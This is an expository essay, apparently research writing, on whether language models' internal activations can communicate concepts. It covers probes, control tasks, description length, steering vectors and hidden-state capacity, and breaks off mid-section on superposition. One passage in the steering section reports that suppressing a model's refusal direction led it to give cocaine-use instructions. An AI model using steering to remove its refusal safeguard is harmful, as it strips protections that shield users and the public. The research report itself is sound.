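# Measuring whether a model's internal representations are rich enough to communicate concepts

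## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers that encode what it has computed about the text so far. Some researchers hope to use these numbers to communicate concepts in both directions between the model and another model or a person. Whether this can work depends on how much information the numbers hold and how similar their structure is to that of the other party's concepts.

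Here, a concept is a way of grouping cases that we can apply to new cases and combine with other groupings. For example, we can use "red" to sort new tomatoes, and combine it with "triangle" to pick out red triangles.

### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, in a table. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

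The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position, weighted by how relevant they are. A feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector. After a few layers, the two vectors for "bank" differ because each now contains information from the words before it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's stored vector, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

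The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, also called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers computes 3,200 of them for a passage of 100 tokens, and they do not all hold the same information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness mostly found these properties easiest to read in the middle layers. Any claim about what a model represents therefore has to name a layer. The existing mathematical theory covers only the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch between the theory and these findings.

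### Features, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that a model's activations encode, such as a word being plural or a review being hostile. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the vector. A direction is an arrow in that space, and the point's distance along the arrow can measure how strongly a feature is present.

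The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features in this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give it a formula. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and their directions are W₁, W₂, …, then the activation is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation is a plain weighted sum.

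The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". But this evidence is uneven. Lee and colleagues report that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

How much the hypothesis claims depends on its wording. The strong version says that every feature a network uses has its own direction. This is false, because models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version says only that some features have directions, and no finding could refute it because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues propose making the claim one case at a time. A feature counts as linearly represented, at a given layer of a given model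 and on given data, if a linear formula predicts it from the activations with an error below a stated tolerance.

The result can depend on which feature researchers test for. In one study, researchers examined a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a named property from activations. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99%, because the model encoded the board in terms of whose piece it was rather than its color.

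A probe's weights are also not automatically the right vector to send when communicating a concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the direction that reads a feature and the direction that changes it are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose both directions are (1, 1) in a space with two axes. Doubling the scale of the first axis changes only how the space is described, but it turns the step that adds the feature into (2, 1). The reading weights must become (½, 1) to give the same reading of the same activation, so the two vectors no longer match.

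### Communication as a game

The standard model of communication comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) explains it with Lewis's own example, the lanterns of the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, but can only hang lanterns in a church tower. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns, but can organise the defence. With one lantern for land and two for sea, Revere can match the defence to a route he cannot observe. In general, a sender sees a state of the world and sends a message, a receiver acts on the message, and the pair succeeds if the act is the one the state requires. Researchers call this a signalling game, or a referential game when the receiver's act is to pick out what the sender saw.

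Planer and Godfrey-Smith give a table of payoffs for such a game, in which both players earn the same amount.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Act 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the three states are equally likely. If the sender uses a separate sign for each state, the receiver can choose the best act every time, and the pair earns 4 on average. If the sender uses the same sign in every state, the receiver does best by always choosing act 1 or always choosing act 3, and the average falls to about 1.7. With one sign for state 1 and a shared sign for states 2 and 3, the pair earns about 3.3. Communication therefore comes in degrees, and the payoffs determine how much the pair loses when the signs don't distinguish between states.

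Success in a signalling game does not show that one player has communicated a concept to the other. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, trained pairs of neural networks, a teacher and a student, on games with pictures. In the reference game, both networks saw the same pictures, and the message had to single out one object. In the concept game, the teacher might see some red triangles, and the student had to find red triangles among different pictures. With coloured shapes, students in the reference game classified 97% of pictures correctly for familiar targets and 98% for new ones. Students in the concept game classified 88% and 75% correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Part of that gap comes from harder material, since the concept game included groupings such as "blue or rectangle" that no single object can represent.

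The messages are better evidence than the scores. Teachers in the concept game used much the same sequence of symbols for different red triangles, while teachers in the reference game sent very different messages for them. Networks trained on the reference game also did poorly when Mu and Goodman moved them to the concept game. They had apparently learned to communicate accidental details of a picture.

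With language models, the receiver has an even easier shortcut. An activation may preserve much of the input's wording, so a receiver can recover the words "the tomato is red", read them afresh, and answer correctly. This is copying, which ordinary text does just as well. If a concept has been communicated, the receiver should succeed on new cases. For example, after a message drawn from sentences about red tomatoes, it should be able to sort cars by whether they are red.

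How a game is scored matters for the same reason. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes generative games, in which the receiver reconstructs what the sender saw, from discriminative games, in which the receiver must pick the right candidate from several. Generative games don't require a message to rule anything out, so a good reconstruction doesn't show whether the message would distinguish two similar candidates. Making such distinctions is often the main purpose of a concept.

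### Who sends and who receives

Talk of "communicating with a model" covers three situations, and evidence from one of them seldom settles another.

One model can send its activations directly to another, but the receiver's layers may not be able to use them, even if communication works in the opposite direction. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) trained small maps that feed one image network's activations into another's later layers. The maps often worked well in one direction and badly in the other, because one of the two layers had discarded information that the other kept.

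When a model communicates a concept to a person, something has to convert the model's internal numbers into words, examples or pictures, and the conversion can lose content or add content the model didn't represent. The model may also group cases in a way people have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it reflected a general concept that people had not formed.

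When a person communicates a concept to a model, they start with words and examples, and the model may attach a different grouping to them. Hewitt and colleagues expect such differences even for a concept as ordinary as sentiment, though they assume this and do not measure it. Concepts also differ between people, so "the human concept" is a simplification.

In all three situations it matters whether the receiver can change, because a fixed receiver needs a suitable concept in advance, whereas one that learns may acquire it. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between measuring how well two systems' representations agree, bringing the representations into a shared space, and increasing their agreement. The first two usually leave both systems unchanged, while the third alters at least one of them.

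### Five conditions

Five conditions must hold for a model to communicate one of its own concepts through its activations, and each requires a different measurement.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Presence: the sender's activations encode the concept | Train a probe to read the concept, and try it on new inputs |
| Room: the activations can hold enough concepts at once | Estimate how many features they carry and how much of each activation those features account for |
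| Use: the sender's own output depends on the encoded concept | Alter the encoding and see whether the output changes to suit |
| Match: the receiver's concepts have an arrangement that someone can pair with the sender's | Compare how the two arrange the same items, or fit a translation between them |
| Effect: the message makes the receiver act as the state requires | Send the message, replace or remove it, and score the receiver on new cases |

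Whether a concept counts as present in a representation depends on what is reading it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer's computing power, so the same vector can be informative to a large network and useless to a simple one. A successful probe shows that a model as simple as the probe could read the concept, but a failed probe does not show that the concept is absent.

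Capacity matters because interesting messages combine concepts. Networks can store more features than a vector has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues saw it emerge in very small artificial networks when each feature was rarely active. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature also looks like a faint trace of others.

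For a concept to be communicated, the sender must itself use the information that the receiver gets. A receiver could benefit from information the sender never uses, as a doctor does from a patient's pulse, but that would be measuring the sender, not receiving a concept from it. A probe shows only that the information can be read from the sender's representations, so testing whether the sender uses it requires intervening in the computation.

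A teaching experiment offers evidence that the match between sender and receiver matters. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had machine teachers reveal the labels of a few items to 480 people, who then labelled the rest. Teacher and student saw the items on grids that agreed to varying degrees. Students did about as well with an error-free teacher whose alignment score was 0.3 as with a teacher whose error rate was 40% and whose score was 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates afterwards, by calculation, and the pattern was less clear when the categories ran in columns. Positions on a grid are also a crude substitute for a conceptual scheme. Still, the experiment shows how an expert can fail to teach a student who arranges the material differently.

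The last condition has two parts, which *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) calls positive signalling and positive listening. Positive signalling means that the message varies with what the sender observes or intends, and positive listening means that some message changes the receiver's behaviour. A receiver can ignore an informative message. It can also react to a message incorrectly, so we also need to score whether the change in behaviour was correct.

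### Red and orange

An invented example shows how the first three conditions can hold while communication fails. One language model reads descriptions of peppers, and a second has to sort the peppers into crates, red on the left and orange on the right. A probe on the first model's activations separates red from orange in every new description. The activations also have room to encode size and variety. Replacing the pattern for red with the pattern for orange changes the first model's own answer from "red" to "orange".

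The second model, however, has a single concept that covers both colours. A translation that sends each incoming vector to the receiver's nearest concept maps red and orange to the same one, so every pepper goes left. If the two colours are equally common, half the peppers end up in the wrong crate, which is no better than sending no message.

More work on the sender would not have exposed the fault. An overall comparison of the two models might also have missed it, because the receiver could distinguish 44 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten colour terms. If the task were instead to separate ripe peppers from green ones, the same sender and receiver would do it perfectly with the same messages.

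### Enough for what

No accepted threshold exists above which a representation counts as rich enough, and there are reasons to doubt that a general one could exist. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing a more flexible map between two representations never lowers their similarity score. Two networks may therefore score as different under a strict comparison and nearly identical under a permissive one. The result also depends on the task. On a set of photographs with 100 fine categories grouped into 20 broad ones, pairs of layers were almost always at least as interchangeable for the broad categories as for the fine ones. These experiments used only image networks, but the proofs do not depend on the kind of input. Almudévar and Ortega set the cut-off for "high" similarity at 95% of the original accuracy, which is only a convention.

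Whether a model's representations are rich enough depends on the concepts, the receiver and the task, so the question can be answered only when all three are specified. We then ask whether the receiver, given messages from a particular layer of the model, can apply the concepts to new cases well enough for the task. Average accuracy can still be misleading. For example, if one coin in a hundred is counterfeit, a receiver with no concept of a counterfeit accepts every coin as real and is right 99% of the time.

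## Testing whether a named concept is present and used

The usual way to find out whether a model encodes a particular concept is to train a probe for it. For the concept "red", the steps are as follows.

1. Collect descriptions of red things and of things in other colours, and label each one. The two sets should differ in as little else as possible, because the probe can learn any difference between them.
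2. Choose a layer and a position in the text. Many researchers use the last token, since attention can by then have brought in information from the whole passage. They often repeat the test at several layers.
3. Run the model on the descriptions, record the activations, and train the probe on them. The model itself stays fixed.
4. Test the probe on new descriptions, preferably from a different context. If it learned from vegetables, try it on cars.
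5. Compare its score with baselines, such as always guessing the commoner label, or training the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the red things and low for the others. A more flexible probe first passes h through a hidden layer or two of its own, so it can find properties that no weighted sum would reveal.

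A probe for a concept can score well even if the model doesn't have that concept. An activation often preserves most of the input's wording, and a flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from that. It may memorise that ketchup and fire engines are red. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which may learn to label "walk" as a verb regardless of its role in the sentence. Poorly chosen examples can also produce a misleading score. If most of the red peppers are "sweet" and most of the green ones "bitter", a probe that detects sweetness will appear to detect red.

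### Checking a probe against random labels

The standard check on memorising dates from 2019, when Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), tested probes on ELMo, a language model of the generation before today's. The probes had to tag each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang then made a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

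selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

and got these results for two probes on the same layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

On the real tags alone, the two probes look equally good. But the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly all of an arbitrary list, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. The score doesn't show whether the probe read grammatical information from the activations or learned the tags word by word. The linear probe memorises less, though 71% is still substantial. Cutting the hidden layer of the other probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

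Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network, so by accuracy alone the second layer looks barely better than the untrained network. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identities are harder to read from the second layer, which would make a probe there rely more on grammar.

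*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorising, so the task hardly resembles the one it is supposed to control for. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads a property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. Activations encode which word is present, and the random tag depends only on the word, so a good score on random tags is partly due to the representation, not just the probe.

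Random word labels expose only memorising, which is a larger gap and, I think, the most important one for communicating concepts. The sweetness detector would pass with high selectivity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property, but that claims too much unless the examples also rule out other properties that accompany it.

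Some researchers now design controls to rule out a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by a large average margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

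### How much work the probe has to do

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how hard it was to find the pattern. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this difficulty by treating a probe as a way to compress labels. In this setup, Alice wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible to Bob, who has only the activations.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each "red" or "not red". Sending them outright takes 1,000 bits. Alice can use fewer bits by first sending only 100 labels outright. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next 300. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability near 1 takes very few. They retrain on all 400, and Alice sends the last 600 in the same way.

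If the activations separate red cleanly, the probe might give the right label a probability of 0.8 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 400. The total is then 100 + 97 + 44 = 241 bits. With random labels the probe might still be guessing after 100 examples and reach 0.8 after 400, for a total of 100 + 300 + 193 = 593 bits. Trained on everything, both probes could end up equally accurate, but one of them needed far more help. In general, with K possible labels and t₁ of them in the first block, the cost is

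L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. Voita and Titov call this the online code. Their other version, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, given a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand and the distribution β that training produces. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels once Bob has the probe.

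They repeated the ELMo experiment with the variational code and a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

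For the word vectors, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, since those vectors identify the word but contain nothing about its sentence, and a random tag depends only on the word. Code length is still shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy favoured the random tags in eight of them, and code length favoured the random tags in none.

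### Usable information

Both remedies depend on what kind of probe we allow. The theory of usable information from Xu and colleagues makes that choice explicit. For a family V of possible readers, such as all linear probes, the information that activations X provide about labels Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss per label, in bits, that any probe in the family achieves without the activations, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with them. If half the things are red, the loss without the activations is 1 bit per label. If the best linear probe reduces that to 0.2 bits on new examples, the activations hold 0.8 bits per label that a linear probe can use.

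Mutual information, the usual measure, puts no limit on what the reader can compute. By this measure, a layer can never hold more information about a label than the input text did, so mutual information reveals little about what the model has computed. Usable information counts only what a limited reader can extract. It can grow from layer to layer, because a layer may compute something that a linear reader could not have extracted from the text.

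For communication, the natural choice of V is the set of functions the receiver can compute. If the receiver applies a fixed linear map, the representation should be tested with linear probes, even if a deep network could extract more. Description length suits a receiver that still has to learn, because it also reflects how many examples are needed to find the pattern. Suppose two layers support equally accurate probes, but one of them needs ten times as many labelled examples. That difference would affect a receiver that learns from a handful of messages, but not one that is already fully trained.

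### Chess concepts, layer by layer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They looked for six concepts from human chess, including knight outposts, where pawns support a knight deep in the opponent's position, and control of the centre. They trained three kinds of probe on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using positions labelled by experts.

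With training and testing both on standard chess, the best score was 85.68%, for pawn play in the centre. The best type of probe reached roughly 80 to 85% for well-defined concepts in the early layers. By layer 15, most scores had fallen to between 50 and 65%, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model uses human concepts at first and increasingly alien ones closer to the choice of move.

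The decline is clear, but I don't think the study establishes that explanation. Layer 2 is close to the raw board, so a probe could itself compute whether there are pawns in the centre. Lomasov and colleagues report no random-label control or untrained-network baseline, so the 85% could reflect the board and the probe more than anything the model had computed.

Low scores in the deeper layers are also ambiguous. Two of the three probes used only one position in the input, the one for the chosen move, and the concept may be present elsewhere or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The third, a small neural network, used all 79 positions. On standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points below logistic regression on a single position, even though its inputs included that position's activation. Its low scores must therefore be partly due to the difficulty of training it, which makes them poor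 evidence that a concept is missing.

The study is stronger on testing the probes in a different context. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the strategic ideas intact. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The best probe for knight outposts scored 83.60% on standard chess and 72.36% on Chess960, and the best probe for control of the centre scored 77.19% and 72.91%. The paper's abstract gives the overall drop as 10 to 20%, but the drops in its results table range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Most of what the probes had learned therefore carried over, even though the model plays far worse in Chess960.

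### From presence to use

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on a model's activations with asking the same model directly. On AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by AI agents, the best probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score of 0.850, while the model itself scored 0.426 when asked. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the gap may come from the probe's training, which taught it what the benchmark counts as harmful, but the activations still contained information that the model's answers used poorly.

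To test for use, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction, they can remove the concept with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

which leaves the activation with no component along v. If v is the direction for red, a model reading about a red pepper should now be unable to name its colour but still able to give its size. If it loses the size as well, the edit has done general damage. Changing the activation by the same amount in a random direction provides a further check.

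The other method, steering, adds the direction:

h′ = h + εv

ε sets how strongly the concept is added, and a negative ε suppresses it. Adding the vector for red while the model reads about a green pepper should make it call the pepper red. A better test is whether it also calls the pepper ripe and puts it in the crate for red ones. A vector that only makes the word "red" more likely would change the first answer but not the others.

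Removing a concept is a more direct test of use than adding one. If removal changes the behaviour, the model was relying on the concept or on something correlated with it. Adding a concept shows that later layers can respond to that vector, perhaps at a strength that never occurs in normal operation. Removing and adding can also require different vectors, as with the reading and writing directions of Yao and colleagues. Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with translation. English and Chinese are easy to tell apart, but the direction that separates them is not guaranteed to turn one into the other. They found that it often does, and they call the reason a fundamental open question.

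### Steering with hundreds of concepts

*Science* published the work in February 2026. The experiments covered 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News lists in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* as fears, experts, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept and using it to steer the model took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics processor.

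For each layer they trained a nonlinear predictor f to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then computed

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(hᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at example i. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most across all n examples. The model was steered by adding the concept vectors to its activations as it wrote its answer.

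Several of the vectors did more than make a word more likely. When asked "What is Newton known for?", a Llama model normally described Isaac Newton. With the vector for Cam Newton, an American football player, it described a football career. A vector from linear regression did worse, leading the model to say that Newton had invented baseball. Another vector, learned from appliance reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, made the model's own reviews of 100 other items gradually more or less positive, so the vector seems to encode how positive a review is, not just whether it is positive or negative. A vector for JavaScript made models rewrite Python programs in that language. The researchers ran 15 of the programs that an AI judge had given top marks. Fourteen passed their tests, and the other passed after they removed one stray bracket.

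Concepts should apply to new cases and combine with one another, and two findings suggest that these vectors do both. The researchers report that the vectors transferred across human languages, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. They also added vectors for different concepts together at every layer and got answers with both properties, such as dishonest content in Shakespearean style. This shows that the vectors can combine, but a style and a subject rarely compete, so a harder test would be to combine two concepts that restrict each other, such as "red" and "triangle".

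The researchers also suppressed the concept of refusal, and a model that would normally have declined gave instructions for using cocaine. This is better evidence of use than the steered personas, because refusal was already part of the model's ordinary behaviour and suppressing it had the effect they predicted.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) derives each persona vector from training prompts. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half omit it. The resulting vector could therefore encode the instruction to play a part as much as it encodes the fear. It might work perfectly for steering and still be the wrong vector for recognising a frightened character in a novel.

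### When an intervention fails

Failure to steer a model with a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues retested the same 512 concepts on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Chat models mark the start of each reply with a few formatting tokens, and the earlier study had taken its activations from one of these. With that token, 49.3% of the concepts could steer the model. Choosing a token at each layer by how much attention it paid to the instruction raised this to 78.2%, and the full method reached about 95%. Hundreds of concepts had therefore seemed absent, or at least unusable, because of where the researchers took the activation. For the fears, one formatting token gave 74.5% and another about 10%.

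Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which vectors would work. Their vector μ is the average difference between activations with and without the desired behaviour. They compared its length with the spread inside each group:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's choices. Bhattarai and Alhanai then built artificial activations with a known true direction, and the ratio closely tracked how near μ came to that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Many failures therefore likely occurred because noisy examples gave a poor estimate of the direction. The evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge, but the ratio takes little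 compute and seems worth checking before concluding that a concept is absent.

The model can also undo the change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In an example from AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, the researchers added a direction for human body positions while the model was explaining probability. The model began to write about body positions, stopped to say it had made a mistake, and gave a correct explanation with the steering still on. Anyone who scored only the final answer would have concluded that the added direction had no effect. Removing a direction can mislead in a similar way, because the model may hold the same information in other directions, or later layers may recompute it from earlier tokens. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't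 prove that the model wasn't using the removed direction.

An intervention can also succeed but change other behaviours. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on two models and found that some combinations of method, model and target severely disrupted behaviours they weren't meant to change. This matters for communication because a vector that makes the receiver treat peppers as red and also makes it more agreeable conveys more than the concept.

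### Only the concepts someone has named

Every method here begins with a person choosing a concept and finding examples of it. In the MIT News account, Radhakrishnan compares unsupervised searches to fishing with a big net, and the team's own method to using bait for the right species. The team's 512 concepts include a fear of buttons because someone put it on the list. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suspect that a general concept lay behind AlphaGo's 37th move. If so, it had no name, and nobody could have labelled the examples needed to train a probe for it. Communicating through activations would be most valuable for unnamed concepts like this, since words already work reasonably well for the rest.

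Probes also test concepts one at a time. Five hundred successful probes don't show that a single activation can hold five hundred concepts at once, or even twenty, because each probe may have learned from examples in which few other concepts were present. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, so a linear readout can recover only a limited number of features together. Finding that limit, or directions that nobody has named, requires methods that start from the activations, such as sparse autoencoders.

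## Counting the concepts an activation can hold

Supporters of sending activations between models often argue that text carries too little information. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) gives figures of about 15 bits for one token and about 40,000 bits for one hidden state. If the two figures measured the same thing, a single hidden state could replace a message of more than 2,600 tokens.

A token from a vocabulary of V tokens conveys at most log₂ V bits, which is exactly 15 for a vocabulary of 32,768 and about 17 for the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 models. Tokens in real text convey less because a reader can often guess what comes next, as with "Bridge" after "the Golden Gate".

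The figure for hidden states is a storage size, the number of dimensions multiplied by the bits used to store each number. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) multiplies 2,560 dimensions by 16 bits to get 40,960 bits. Liu describes a larger state of at least 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, which is at least 131,072 bits, so the familiar figure of 40,000 probably comes from the smaller example.

Storage size is a poor guide to usable information. Saving the same activations at 32 bits instead of 16 doubles their storage size but adds nothing that the model has computed. A model's weights show a similar pattern. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured the capacity of small transformers and found that training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

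*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) offers a more careful formula for the capacity of a message made of N vectors:

C = N · d_eff · log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry information, and B is the number of values the receiver can tell apart in each. A state with 500 such coordinates and four distinguishable values in each could convey 1,000 bits, regardless of how many bits the computer used to store it. This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. Some of what an activation holds is also useless to a receiver, such as the noise and spurious correlations that *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) mentions.

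### Reading text back from one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector a language model can use. They put one trainable vector at the start of the model's input, where a token's vector would normally go. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. They then calculated

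information gain = H(passage) − H(passage | vector)

where H is the number of bits the model needs to encode the passage, first without the vector and then with it. The subtraction matters because a language model can predict much of an ordinary passage unaided.

| Model | Storage at 16 bits per number | Longest passage from a book | Information gain, books | Information gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
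| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 32,768 bits | 512 tokens | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65,536 bits | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

Both models used only about 7% of the vector's stored bits. For the larger model, that equals about 290 tokens at 17 bits each. It could reproduce only 792 tokens of random words, about half as many as from a book, but the information gain was nearly the same. The vector's capacity therefore seems to be limited by bits rather than tokens, with the model itself supplying the predictable part of the text.

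*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found a weakness in the earlier study's scoring, which counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens while seeing the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the larger Llama model had to write the 1,568-token passages on its own, its average accuracy was about 40%, because one early mistake ruined everything after it. Tarasov and colleagues instead lengthened each passage one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. They still reached an average of 1,438 tokens and a gain of 4,391 bits, so the earlier estimate of capacity largely holds.

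The vector does not hold the meaning of the passage in a form the model can use. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell even though the model could still read the original text. When the model had to write its answers, it lost almost all of its ability to answer. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored that ability. The vector had apparently steered the model into reciting a particular text, which is copying rather than communicating a concept.

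These vectors also come from a long search for the best possible input, and a model does not produce anything like them when processing text. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy, or average information content, of ordinary hidden states in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The estimate rose with the amount of preceding text, then levelled off at a fixed value for each layer. The paper interprets this as a limit on each layer's bandwidth, beyond which the layer discards or distorts information. But distant text matters less for predicting the next token, so the levelling-off doesn't prove that the layer is full.

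Bits also don't convert into concepts at a fixed rate. Signalling whether a concept applies takes one bit if it applies half the time, but only about 0.011 bits on average if it applies to one case in 1,000. At that rate, 4,866 bits would cover more than 400,000 independent concepts, with about 430 of them present at once. Whether a receiver could pick them out depends on how they are arranged in the vector.

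### How superposition works

In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own direction at right angles to all the others, so the features never interfere. A vector with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 such directions. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap slightly.

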